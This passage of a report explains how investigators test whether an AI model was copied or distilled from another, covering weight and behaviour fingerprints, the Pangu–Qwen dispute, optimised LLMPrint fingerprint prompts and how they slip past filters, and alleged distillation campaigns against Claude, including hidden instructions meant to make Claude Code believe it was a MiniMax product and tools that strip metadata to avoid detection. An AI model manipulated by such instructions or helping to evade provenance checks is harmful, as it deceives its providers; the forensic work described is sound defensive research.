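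For each Nemotron model, they found its 15 nearest neighbours in Cisco's catalogue of 184 models and counted how many were Qwen models. They did the same with the 100 nearest in VAIL's catalogue of 1,159. The average shares were:

| Documented origin of the Nemotron model | Cisco (weights) | VAIL (behaviour) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen weights | 20.9% | 28.1% |
| NVIDIA's own weights | 11.9% | 20.4% |
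| Llama weights | 0.0% | 3.9% |
| Qwen's share of the whole catalogue | 12.0% | 14.9% |

Both tools put the groups in the expected order. To test how easily this could happen by chance, Chang and colleagues shuffled the group labels 100,000 times and calculated *p* = (*r* + 1)/100,001, where *r* is the number of shuffles that followed the expected order at least as strongly as the real labels did. For Cisco's tool, *r* was 0, giving a *p* of 0.00001.

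The result is much weaker for any single model. A share of 20.9 per cent is about three neighbours out of 15, and chance would give about two. With Cisco's tool, the shares for individual models ranged from 7 to 33 per cent both for those built on Qwen and for those built on NVIDIA's own weights. An investigator who found five Qwen models among a Nemotron model's 15 nearest neighbours could not tell from that count which group it belonged to. The neighbour count may understate what the tool can do, since closely related Nemotron models probably fill many of the 15 places. Comparing each model directly with its documented parent would be more informative for a theft case.

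VAIL's figure for NVIDIA's own models might be higher because NVIDIA has used Qwen models to generate training data. Training on that data could affect a model's behaviour without leaving any Qwen weights in it. Chang and colleagues mention this possibility but say they can't separate its effect from that of differences between the catalogues.

All four authors work for Cisco or VAIL, whose own tools they were testing. They also suggest that buyers of AI systems could combine disclosure with technical checks, which would create demand for such tools. However, the ancestry labels come from public documents, and the study includes the full list of Nemotron models, so outsiders can check that part. The study is also modest in its claims, stating that similarity, even between weights, is not enough on its own to prove descent.

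### The dispute over Huawei's Pangu model

On 30 June 2025, Huawei published the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a model with many experts that it had trained on its own Ascend chips. Four days later, a group calling itself HonestAGI posted the paper by Yoon and colleagues on GitHub. Yoon and colleagues claimed that Huawei had made Pangu from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B by "upcycling", which means turning an ordinary model into one with many experts and training it further.

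The main evidence was the spread of the attention matrices. The two models' curves had correlations of 0.867 for the query matrices, 0.928 for the keys, 0.939 for the values and 0.973 for the outputs, averaging 0.927. In a comparison of twelve models, most pairs scored between 0.3 and 0.7. Yoon and colleagues found a similar resemblance in the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately after attention. They also showed that the curves barely changed in several known descendants, including a Qwen model that Alibaba itself had upcycled.

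According to Dunya News' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, besides copying, the paper alleged possible copyright violation, invented information in Huawei's technical reports and false claims about its investment in training. Further evidence came from zhangxinyue (2025), who reported on the Chinese technology site TMTPost that Huawei's published code contained the notice "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group".

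Huawei's research division, Noah's Ark Lab, replied on 5 July that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" (Reuters, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, 2025). It acknowledged using some open-source code from other language models and said it had followed the licences and marked the copyright (Yicai Global, *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*). It did not say which models the code came from (VOI, *Huawei Denies Model AI Pangu Plagiarizing Alibaba's Qwen*).

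That reply accounts for the copyright notice but not the correlations. The notice was in the code, and a team can use Qwen's code to build a network and then train it from its own random weights.

The correlations are strong evidence only if unrelated models rarely score that high, and Yoon and colleagues gave no false positive rate. Some pairs within the Qwen family reached about 0.9, not far below the disputed 0.927 for Pangu and Qwen. Tong and colleagues later tested the measure and found that two models with different random starting values scored 0.950, higher than Pangu and Qwen, while a true descendant that had been further trained on code scored only 0.489.

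These two failures are weaker evidence against the measure than they seem, because they involved small models with only twelve layers. Each curve therefore had twelve points, and Yoon and colleagues had warned that the measure might not work below one billion weights. On the 58 full-sized models from LeafBench, Tong and colleagues found that the measure separated derived from unrelated models almost perfectly, and slightly better than their own method by one standard score. This makes the match with Qwen harder to dismiss.

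But those models are a much easier test than Pangu. According to Huawei's documentation, Pangu was trained on 13 trillion tokens, while CodeLlama, one of the most heavily retrained models that Tong and colleagues checked, was retrained on 500 billion. Yoon and colleagues present Pangu as proof that the fingerprint survives 13 trillion tokens of training (15 trillion in their conclusion). This is circular, because it assumes that Pangu came from Qwen, which is what the fingerprint is supposed to show. They also accuse Huawei of fabrication in the technical report that the 13 trillion figure comes from. If the figure is false, Pangu can't be used to judge how durable the fingerprint is.

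The accusers are hard to assess. The paper lists six names under "Honest AGI Community", but zhangxinyue describes a single unnamed author who claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica. The analysis disappeared from GitHub, though The Decoder found an archived copy. The South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns, called the accusers whistle-blowers in *Huawei defends AI models as home-grown after whistle-blowers raise red flags*, but the measurements in the paper required no inside knowledge. Alibaba had not responded to requests for comment when VOI published its report.

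The correlations are a reason to examine Pangu more closely, but they are far from proof that it came from Qwen. Both models' weights are public, so independent researchers could apply SELF or the second test by Zhu and colleagues, which can compare models with different architectures. Huawei could also release its early checkpoints and training logs, as Upstage did in South Korea. If this evidence confirmed that Pangu descends from Qwen, the dispute would be about whether Huawei had followed the licence and told the truth about how it made the model, not whether it had stolen the weights, because Alibaba had published them for others to use.

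## Testing a model that can only be queried

If Birch offers its model only through an API, a court may be unwilling to order Birch to hand over the weights on suspicion alone. Alder's investigator then has to start with the model's answers.

### Comparing next words

Even after some further training, a model usually continues sentences much as its parent did. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, built a test on this:

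1. Collect prompts. They had five commercial models write unfinished sentences of five to twenty words, such as "Scholars carefully examined the fragile". They avoided sentences that every model would finish in the same way, such as "To be or not to".
2. Send the same prompts to the suspect, the source and several control models, and record only the first token of each answer.
3. Calculate how often the suspect gives the same token as the source, and how often it gives the same token as each control.
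4. For each control, use a z-test, a standard way of comparing two percentages, to check whether the suspect agrees more often with the source than with that control.
5. Correct for the number of comparisons, since each one is another chance of a lucky result. The Holm–Bonferroni method sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest. With ten controls and an overall limit of 5 per cent, the smallest must be no more than 0.05/10, the next no more than 0.05/9, and so on up to 0.05 for the last. The test reports the suspect as derived only if every comparison passes.

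If the API gives varying answers to the same prompt, the investigator repeats the prompt and takes the most common first token. An investigator with no particular source in mind can start from a list of possible parents, find the model closest to the suspect, and compare it with all the others.

Nikolić and colleagues tried this second version on more than 600 models from Hugging Face, with between 30 million and 4 billion weights. With 3,000 prompts per model, its precision was 90 to 95 per cent, which means that 5 to 10 per cent of its positive findings were wrong. Its recall, the share of derived models it found, was 80 to 90 per cent. (For some of the smaller models they inferred the true parent from names or similar weights, so a few of the errors may be in the labels.)

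The test's precision rose to nearly 100 per cent when it had a single suspected parent to check. But the experiment used randomly chosen models as the wrong parents, whereas an accuser usually names a parent because the suspect model already resembles it.

### How the controls decide the result

Suppose Birch's model agrees with Alder's on 620 of 1,000 prompts, and with the closest control on 500. The average of the two rates is 0.56, and the test statistic is

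*z* = (0.62 − 0.50) / √(0.56 × 0.44 × 2/1,000) = 5.4

If the true rates were equal, a gap this large in the source's favour would occur about once in 30 million tests. That passes even the strictest of the Holm–Bonferroni limits. (The formula treats the two counts as if they came from different prompts. A paired test would be more exact, and would probably make the result stronger.)

This rules out luck in the choice of prompts, but Birch's model might resemble Alder's for some other reason. Suppose both models specialise in medical notes, while all the controls are general chatbots. The result could change completely if the investigator added a more suitable control:

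| Closest control | Prompts on which it agrees with the suspect | *z* | *p* | Is the suspect significantly closer to the source? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General chatbot | 500 | 5.4 | 0.00000003 | Yes |
| Unrelated medical model | 610 | 0.5 | 0.32 | No |
| Model secretly derived from Alder's | 630 | −0.5 | 0.68 | No |

Any control that agreed with the suspect on about 585 prompts or more would overturn the first result. That would be correct in the second row, where ordinary medical phrasing explains the resemblance, but a mistake in the third, where the control is itself a copy and hides a real derivation.

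Two models can agree often even when neither was copied from the other. In the study, GPT-2 large, from OpenAI, and Megatron-GPT2, which NVIDIA trained separately, gave the same next token on 64 per cent of prompts, compared with an average of 33 per cent for all pairs of base models.

When Nikolić and colleagues used only four controls, chosen at random, precision fell to 55 per cent among general-purpose models. In a more varied collection, which included medical and coding models, it fell below 10 per cent, so more than nine in ten accusations would have been wrong.

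Adding prompts doesn't solve this problem, because with enough prompts any small difference becomes statistically significant, whether or not it comes from copying. If the source agrees with the suspect on 62 per cent of prompts and a control on 59 per cent, *p* is 0.085 with 1,000 prompts but about 0.000007 with 10,000. Precision in the study fell slightly as the number of prompts rose above 1,000.

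Nikolić and colleagues recommend controls that match the source's purpose and abilities but clearly aren't ancestors of the suspect. In a dispute, it would also be sensible to settle the list of controls before anyone runs the test and to let Birch nominate some of them, since Birch has a strong incentive to find the unrelated model that most resembles its own.

### Prompts built around the source

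Random sentences waste many queries, because unrelated models often continue them the same way. Nikolić and colleagues got similar accuracy from 500 prompts instead of 3,000 by generating 64 candidates at a time and keeping the one on which known models disagreed most. Prompts chosen this way are not independent of one another, so the *p*-values lose their formal guarantee.

LLMPrint, the method in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, goes further and builds about 300 prompts around the source model. Each begins with an instruction to output a random word and ends with a string of tokens that a program keeps adjusting. The program also picks two words, say "river" and "copper". It adjusts the string until the source slightly prefers "river" to "copper" and prefers "river" to everything else. To do this, it minimises

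log(1 + *e*^(*b* − *a*)) + *α*|*a* − *b*| + *β* max(0, *c* − *a*)

where *a* and *b* are the source's scores for "river" and "copper", *c* is the combined score of all other tokens, and *α* and *β* set the balance between the terms. The first term pushes "river" ahead and the second keeps the gap small. A near tie makes the prompt specific to the source, because another model could easily prefer "copper". The third term keeps other words well behind, so that the preference is more likely to survive further training.

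The investigator then counts the prompts on which the suspect model prefers the same word as the source, and sets a threshold by running the same test on models known to be unrelated. If those models matched the source on 50 per cent of prompts on average, with a standard deviation of 5 points, a threshold three standard deviations above the average would be 65 per cent.

If the API reports the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens, one query per prompt is enough. If it returns only text, the investigator sends each prompt about 100 times and counts the answers, which takes 30,000 queries. Alder would need about 60 hours on one graphics processor to build the prompts for a model with eight billion weights.

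The researchers tested LLMPrint on five source models, with 463 further-trained and 230 quantised descendants. Using only the models' text output, it identified between 81 and 98 per cent of a source's descendants and wrongly flagged at most 1.5 per cent of unrelated models. TRAP, an older method, wrongly flagged at least half of the unrelated models when they tried it on Llama-3-8B. However, the unrelated models all descended from the other four sources, so LLMPrint's false positive rate is based on far fewer independent comparisons than there were unrelated models.

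Most of the descendants that LLMPrint missed had also lost much of their general ability. An attacker who knew the secret prompts and word pairs could evade the test completely, while one who knew only the general method almost never could. Alder therefore has to keep the prompts secret, but running the test reveals them to Birch. The prompts may look odd enough to attract attention, although two filters designed to catch such prompts let 95 and 81 per cent of them through. An investigator would be wise to have a neutral witness record the first round of answers, in case Birch changes its model before the second.

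### A set of possible ancestors

A test that names a single parent would have to leave out one of Miqu's two known ancestors, Mistral's model or Meta's Llama 2. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, designed a procedure that returns a set of possible ancestors instead:

1. For each prompt, measure how far each candidate's answer is from the suspect's. In the simplest version, the distance is 0 if the next tokens match and 1 if they don't.
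2. Find the candidate whose average distance is lowest compared with the others.
3. For each prompt, shuffle the distances among the candidates at random, and see how far the closest candidate now stands out. Do this 1,000 times.
4. If at most 5 per cent of the shuffles produce a candidate that stands out as much as the real one, move the real one into the set.
5. Repeat with the remaining candidates until none of them stands out.

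The stated guarantee is that, given enough prompts, the set has at least a 95 per cent chance of containing every true ancestor. Qiu and colleagues checked this on 455 models with 135 million to 3 billion weights. When 50 candidates included two true ancestors, the set contained both 96 per cent of the time and had 2.1 members on average. The procedure needs only text from the suspect, but it needs a lot. Qiu and colleagues used 100,000 prompts, and performance levelled off somewhere between 15,000 and 70,000. Halving the difference between how close the ancestors and the unrelated candidates are to the suspect means the procedure needs about four times as many prompts.

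The guarantee limits the chance of missing an ancestor to 5 per cent. It does not limit false accusations, since a set containing every candidate would always satisfy it. The small sets in the experiments suggest that unrelated models were seldom included, but Qiu and colleagues drew the unrelated candidates at random. They note that a larger pool is more likely to include models from the same family that resemble the true source.

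The guarantee also fails if heavy retraining has left the ancestor no closer to the suspect than the other candidates, because the procedure will stop before reaching it. The procedure can identify only models that are among the candidates, so in Miqu's case it could have found Mistral's unpublished model only if Mistral had supplied it.

Qiu and colleagues suggest that an accused developer could use the first *p*-value as a "non-infringement score". The score averaged above 0.85 for models with no ancestor among the candidates and close to zero for those with one. A high score helps the defence, but it shows only that the test found no link.

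### Whether the results hold for larger models

A model with a trillion weights is 250 times as large as the largest one Nikolić and colleagues tested. The best evidence on larger models comes from LLMPrint, which also worked well on models with 14 and 20 billion weights.

These methods can be applied to models of any size, but their error rates might depend on size. Larger models have usually been trained on more of the same public text, so unrelated ones may give matching answers more often. Commercial services often add hidden instructions, and some models write out their reasoning before they answer. The first word of an answer may then depend more on these settings than on the weights. Good controls are also harder to find for large models, since only a few companies train them.

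The general approach will probably work on the largest models, but the 90 to 95 per cent precision shouldn't be quoted for them. An investigator would have to measure the error rate again, using known relatives and unrelated models close to the suspect model's size.

### The order of the training data

Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, found that models trained independently on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its real descendant. They instead looked for signs of the order in which the source model was trained on its texts, which two developers are very unlikely to share by chance.

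Developers normally shuffle the texts at random before training. Because of the fading memory that Choi and colleagues measured, the model remembers texts from later in training slightly better, and models derived from it keep this pattern. The title refers to a palimpsest, a parchment on which traces of older writing remain under the new.

The investigator takes a random sample of the source's training texts and finds the probability the suspect assigns to each. Some texts are easier to predict than others, so the investigator adjusts for this with an unrelated reference model. The investigator then measures the rank correlation between the adjusted probabilities and the order in which the texts appeared in the source's training.

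If the suspect has no connection with that training run, there should be no correlation, even if it learned from the same texts. The random shuffle therefore lets investigators calculate an exact *p*-value without using control models to estimate how much resemblance is normal. The correlations are usually only between 0.001 and 0.1, but they become convincing over many texts. With a million texts, a correlation of 0.01 is ten standard deviations from zero, which would happen by chance about once in 10²³ tests.

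Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned descendants of Pythia and OLMo models with 1 to 12 billion weights. In all but six cases, *p* was at most one in 100 million. The three weakest results among the Pythia descendants came from models that had become much worse at predicting text, so their makers would have escaped detection only by damaging the models. In another experiment, the researchers could still detect the order of an OLMo model's first pass through the data after it had trained on a further 2.3 trillion tokens, although this took 256 million tokens of queries.

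The test also exposed an apparent mistake in published documentation. Pythia-2.8b-deduped, a model researchers often use, is documented as trained on data with duplicate texts removed. But its probabilities matched the training order of the version with duplicates (*p* = 10⁻⁶⁰).

The investigator needs the source's training order and, ideally, an API that reports probabilities. Rough estimates of the probabilities from text answers also worked. The Pythia tests used about 100,000 tokens each and the OLMo tests 5 million.

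A second version needs no queries and works on already published text, such as posts by a suspected bot. The developer retrains the last part of the source model several times with the training texts in a different order, then checks whether the original model assigns the posts a higher probability than the retrained versions do. With a seven-billion-weight OLMo model, 640 tokens of text gave a median *p* of 0.0014, though the results varied widely because only two retrained versions were available. In experiments with tiny models, the test stopped working once the suspect model had been fine-tuned on as little as 1 per cent of the original amount of data.

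The exact *p*-value is valid only if the training order is genuine. A dishonest accuser could query Birch's model first, sort some texts by the probabilities it gives them, and present the result as Alder's training order. The correlation would then be perfect, but it wouldn't be evidence that Birch's model came from Alder's. Alder can rule this out if it published a hash of the order, or of the random seed that produced it, before Birch's model existed.

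The order doesn't have to stay secret for the test to work. But if Alder had published it and Birch had trained a new model on the same texts in the same sequence, the test could find a correlation even though Birch had copied no weights. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest giving an outside checker the order of a part that is harmless to reveal, such as the Wikipedia articles, if a developer doesn't want to reveal all its data.

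### What a model says about its maker

The investigator can also ask the suspect model who made it, but models often get this wrong. Neowin's *DeepSeek V3 has a problem it keeps claiming to be ChatGPT* quotes DeepSeek's model calling itself "ChatGPT, based on the GPT-4 architecture". *Some models don't identify with their official name*, a LessWrong post from March 2026, reports that the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 introduced itself as Anthropic's Claude when someone typed "hi".

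Several surveys have found that some models misstate their origin. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) found this in 7 of 27 models. *Just Ask* (2026) found that 11 of 41 models named the wrong developer, most often OpenAI. The LessWrong post counted 36 of 102, including any model that named a different developer on at least one prompt.

In *STEMMA*, Krishna and Jain (2026) used 12 indirect prompts that hid a question about the model's identity in stories, puzzles or pictures, with up to three follow-up questions. They held ten conversations per prompt with each of 16 models, leaving out the three picture prompts for models that read only text. The share of conversations in which a model plainly claimed a false identity ranged from almost zero for GPT-5.4-Nano to 82 per cent for MiniMax-M2.5. The prompts were meant to elicit such claims, so the rates in ordinary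 use are probably lower.

A model can have a low rate of correct answers about its identity without naming another developer. In ZenMux's *Data Explorer*, which publishes a model-routing service's own measurements, inclusionAI's models identified themselves correctly only 30.4 per cent of the time, but they hardly ever named a rival, because 70.2 per cent of their answers gave no usable identity.

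There are three common causes of false claims:

- **Web text.** A model has no inner knowledge of who made it. Unless its developer trains it to give the right name, it may give the one that appears most often in similar text. When iFlytek's Spark model said that OpenAI had developed it and gave a link to OpenAI's developer pages, the company blamed widely used training data that contained such links. This may also explain why Claude Sonnet 4.6, asked in Chinese, called itself ChatGPT on one prompt and DeepSeek on another.
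- **Training on another model's outputs.** If thousands of training examples contain "I am Claude", the new model may learn to repeat it. *Who do LLMs self identify as*, another LessWrong post, calls this a common explanation for Kimi's claims to be Claude, and notes that a model's consistency in naming the same rival supports it.
- **Hidden instructions.** A service usually tells the model its name in a system prompt, a set of instructions that the user doesn't see. An app that connects to the same model can change or omit them. Chatbox's *Why Does the Model Claim to Be a Different Model?* warns customers for this reason that a wrong answer doesn't prove fraud, though Chatbox has an interest in saying so, since it sells such an app.

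Li and colleagues attributed the errors to hallucination, because the confused models' answers had different statistical patterns from those of the models they claimed to be. This is good evidence that the confused models weren't just renamed copies, but weaker evidence that they weren't trained on another model's outputs, since such training could teach a model a false name without making all its answers similar.

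A developer can also easily change the name a model gives itself. In Krishna and Jain's tests, the rate of plainly false claims fell from 61 per cent for Kimi K2.5 to 11 per cent for K2.6, and from 74 per cent for Qwen3.5-Plus to 14 per cent for Qwen3.6-Plus. RedUSERS's *Kimi ya no se presenta como Claude* (2026) reported in July that Kimi no longer presented itself as Claude. Better training or a new instruction could produce such a change without altering where the model came from. A company that had knowingly copied a model would probably correct the name before selling it, so a correct answer is weak evidence that the model wasn't copied.

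A model's answers about its origin are therefore leads, and some are stronger than others. Models from many companies name OpenAI as their developer, which they may have learned from web text because OpenAI is mentioned all over the web. If Birch's model repeatedly named Alder, a small company that few websites mention, web text would be a much less likely explanation. The model could still have invented the name, as Baidu's ERNIE apparently did when it named "OpenCore AI" as its origin.

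To follow up such a lead, the investigator should ask the question many times, in several languages and with no system prompt if the API allows it, and save every answer. If the model keeps giving the same name, Alder has a reason to run the statistical tests and to search its own query records for accounts linked to Birch.

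## Detecting a model trained on another model's outputs

Alder's name might keep appearing in the output of Birch's model even though Birch never had a copy of Alder's weights. Birch could have sent Alder's API a few million questions and trained its own model on the answers, a process called distillation. In distillation, the teacher is the model that supplies the answers, and the student is the model trained on them.

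Suppose Alder suspects that Birch trained a model on the answers of Alder's model, which is called distillation. Comparing the two models' weights won't reveal this, because only the answers pass from one model to the other. The evidence has to come from Alder's account records or from the behaviour of Birch's model. The records can show who collected the answers, but not what they did with them. The model's behaviour may show that it learned from Alder's answers, but Birch could have picked those up from the public web, so a strong case needs both kinds of evidence.

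### How a provider links accounts

A single account that sends a million questions is easy to notice, so distillers spread their questions over many accounts. Suppose 400 accounts each send Alder 50 questions a day, no more than a busy customer might. Alder finds that nine payment cards pay for 380 of them. The accounts all stop sending questions at the same hour, and each sends the same long instruction followed by a different medical case. When Alder blocks one account, another continues its list of cases from where it stopped. Alder can follow these shared features from account to account until it has found the whole group.

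Any one of these links could be innocent:

| Shared feature | What it may show | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | One organisation runs the accounts | A university, an office or a privacy service |
| Payment details | One customer pays for them all | A company buying accounts for its staff |
| Timing | One program controls them | Customers in the same time zone |
| Prompt pattern | Somebody is collecting training data | A popular app that adds the same instruction to every question |
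| Request metadata | A particular person or company sent the questions | An employee's private use, or false details |

Request metadata is the details that accompany each question, such as the time, the sender's address and the software that sent it. Alder may need it to identify the customer, since the nine cards could show that one customer controls 380 accounts but not who that customer is.

Resellers make distillation harder to detect. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, but its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes proxy services that resell it there. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. A link between two of its accounts might show only that the same reseller owned them, so an investigator would have to sort individual requests as well as accounts.

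### Anthropic's accusations

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It claimed "high confidence" in each case and gave these grounds:

- **DeepSeek, over 150,000 exchanges.** The accounts sent synchronised traffic and shared payment methods. Request metadata led to specific researchers at the company.
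- **Moonshot AI, over 3.4 million exchanges.** The maker of the Kimi models used hundreds of accounts of various types. Request metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff.
- **MiniMax, over 13 million exchanges.** Request metadata and technical infrastructure pointed to the company, and the timing fitted its public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

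Metadata that leads to particular researchers is the most specific of these grounds. The switch to the new model is weaker evidence of identity, since any keen customer might do the same. Anthropic published an approximation of one prompt but no logs, addresses or names. Publishing those details could show the companies how Anthropic caught them, but without them outsiders can't check the attribution.

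The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of how much each company gained. If the average answer was 1,000 tokens long, DeepSeek collected about 150 million tokens, less than half the amount used to fine-tune the chatbot Vicuna. That might improve particular skills, but it is far too little to account for a whole model. Anthropic nevertheless claimed that the companies' advances "depend in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models", and used this to argue for export controls on chips. Anthropic competes with these companies and already supported the controls.

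Anthropic next accused Alibaba, in a letter presented to US senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren on 10 June, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. Anthropic alleged that operators linked to Alibaba had used nearly 25,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. Business Standard reported that Alibaba denied training its models on the outputs of proprietary ones, and that nobody had independently verified the allegations.

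These figures work out to about 1,152 exchanges per account over 45 days, or 26 a day. A programmer using an AI assistant could send that many in a morning. A limit of 500 a day per account would not have flagged the average account, even though the accounts together sent 640,000 a day. Active accounts probably sent more than 26 a day, because Anthropic may have banned some accounts during the period. If each account lasted only a week, the average would be 165 a day, still well below the limit.

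Anthropic gave larger figures on 10 September, in a report covered by Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) and Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026). The daily averages show how differently the alleged campaigns were spread:

| Alleged campaign | Length | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account per day |
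|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, June letter | 45 days | 28.8 million | Nearly 25,000 | 26 |
| Alibaba, September report | 92 days | 151 million | More than 3,500 | About 470 |
| Moonshot, redirected questions | 10 days | Nearly 300,000 | 5,380 | 6 |
| Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) | 10 days | 770,609 | 273 | 282 |

The two Alibaba periods overlap, so their totals shouldn't be added. Neither outlet explains why the larger total came from about a seventh as many accounts. According to Exame, all the accounts in the September count used one fixed prompt to extract Claude's reasoning, which is how Anthropic linked them. The shared prompt is good evidence that one group ran the accounts, but linking that group to Alibaba requires further evidence.

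The Moonshot figure in the table concerns Anthropic's allegation that Moonshot secretly passed some Kimi customers' questions to Claude and presented Claude's answers as Kimi's. Anthropic said DeepSeek had done something similar. If so, an investigator who queried Kimi through Moonshot's service might have been testing Claude, and the answers would match Claude's even if nobody had trained Kimi on Claude's outputs. The investigator can avoid this by running the model on a separate machine, if its maker has published the weights.

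### The US government's evidence

On 22 July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model, to develop Kimi K3, released six days earlier (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). He also said Moonshot had built an internal platform that switched between routes to American models to avoid detection. He didn't publish his evidence, according to Exame's *Casa Branca acusa chinesa do Kimi K3 de burlar sanções* (2026).

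Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper that month that K3's gains came from original architectural changes, not distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Both accounts could be partly true. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution explained in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that access to another model's outputs mainly helps with post-training. Moonshot could have pretrained a better-designed model and then fine-tuned it on Claude's answers. Its reported denial addresses only the source of K3's gains and doesn't rule out that it used some of Claude's answers.

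The US government restricted Fable on 12 June, and Anthropic responded by switching it off worldwide, according to Business Standard. K3 came out on 16 July. If Moonshot collected any Fable answers, it must have done so before the shutdown, after access returned, or by some other route. Dated query records could show when or how.

The evidence outsiders could see was K3's description of itself. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research published an analysis in which K3 identified itself as Claude in a substantial share of its answers, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. This suggests that Claude's text was in the training data, but it doesn't show that the text came from Fable or that Moonshot collected it.

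SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes a joint advisory issued on 8 September by the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) against six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies alleged that the companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. They listed the models each company had targeted, including Fable 5 for Kimi K3, and the abilities it wanted. MiniMax had allegedly used hidden instructions to try to convince Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, that it was a MiniMax product.

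The agencies described a grey market of resellers known as "transfer stations", staff who shared pools of premium accounts, and software that automatically removed identifying metadata. If that software works well, providers will lose the kind of evidence that led Anthropic to individual researchers, but they will still have other warning signs, such as new accounts that immediately use their full allowance.

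SecureWorld's account mentions no query logs, lists of accounts or training files that an outsider could examine. A provider's logs could show which questions a company sent, but the agencies would need evidence from inside the company, such as messages or training records, to know that the answers were used to train a particular model. They may have such evidence and be keeping it secret to protect their sources.

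Some of the advisory's evidence also overlaps with Anthropic's. It repeats the claim that MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within 24 hours, and it cites industry reports about networks of fraudulent accounts. On those points, the advisory and Anthropic's report shouldn't count as independent confirmations.

The dates in the case against DeepSeek also need explaining. According to SecureWorld, the agencies said that the campaign contributed to the training of DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models, and that it targeted Claude 3.7 and later versions, Gemini 2.5, several GPT-4 variants, GPT-5 and Grok 4. DeepSeek released the original V3 in December 2024 and the original R1 in January 2025. Of the targeted models, only GPT-4 variants existed by then, so the others could have contributed only to later versions of V3 and R1. The timing matters because the agencies also disputed DeepSeek's figure of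 $5.6 million for training V3, arguing that it left out the cost of distilled data.

The agencies wrote that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) notes that awareness is different from direction, and reports that none of the six companies responded to requests for comment. China's Commerce Ministry replied the next day that the accusations had no factual or legal basis. National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* reports that the ministry called distillation a neutral technique and accused the United States of double standards, since American developers had disclosed distilling Chinese models.

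Reporting in November supported parts of the case. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found that distillation of American models had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industry (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, Khaleej Times, 2026). According to VOA, OpenAI said it had disrupted an attempt to extract its models' protected reasoning and linked some of the activity to people associated with Moonshot.

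The most telling report may be one in The Business Times, which cited a person familiar with Z.ai's plans as saying that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation had helped delay the company's next large model. Such safeguards could delay a developer only if it had been relying on other companies' outputs. But the source was anonymous, and the report doesn't identify which provider's outputs Z.ai had been using.

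### Watermarks that pass to the student

A provider can mark its model's answers in a way that may carry over to a model trained on them. In one common design, a secret key and the previous word determine how the vocabulary is split into a green half and a red half. The provider slightly raises the probability that its model picks a green word. After "the patient's", for example, "condition" might be green and "state" red. Text written without the key should be about 50 per cent green, but a model trained on enough marked text may also use green words slightly more often.

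The investigator collects *n* tokens from the suspect model, finds the green share *g*, and calculates

*z* = (*g* − 0.5) / √(0.25/*n*)

If 51 per cent of 100,000 tokens are green, *z* is 6.3, which would happen by chance less than once in a billion tests. With 10,000 tokens, the same share gives a *z* of only 2. The formula assumes that the tokens are independent, so the investigator should count each repeated phrase only once.

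Unlike a weight comparison, this test needs only text from the suspect model. But Alder's customers publish its answers online, so Birch might collect them in an ordinary web crawl and end up with a faintly marked model without using Alder's API. Alder could reduce this risk by using a separate key for accounts it already suspects. If Birch's model then showed that key's pattern, Alder would have evidence linking those accounts to the model.

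Paraphrasing the answers or mixing them with text from other teacher models would weaken the watermark. Using a teacher to grade answers leaves even less to detect, because a score such as seven out of ten has no wording that could carry a watermark. DeepSeek's alleged campaign included using Claude this way for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts.

The independent researchers behind *How To Catch a Distilled Model*, a LessWrong post, tried a more elaborate mark on two Qwen models:

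1. They picked neurons in the teacher that are active fairly often, but in no more than half of cases.
2. They assigned each neuron a secret pattern of plus and minus signs for 256 tokens.
3. They fine-tuned the teacher so that, whenever one of these neurons is active, the tokens marked plus become slightly more likely and those marked minus slightly less.
4. They trained a smaller student on the teacher's outputs.
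5. They tested whether the student's predictions shifted in the same way on texts that activate the teacher's neuron.

For each token, they subtract its log probability on texts that don't activate the neuron from its log probability on texts that do. They multiply each difference by the token's sign and average the results. Suppose "ship" has a plus sign, "salt" and "window" have minus signs, and the differences are 0.04, −0.02 and 0.01, respectively. The score is (0.04 + 0.02 − 0.01)/3, or about 0.017. They then compare the student's overall score with the scores for 1,000 random patterns.

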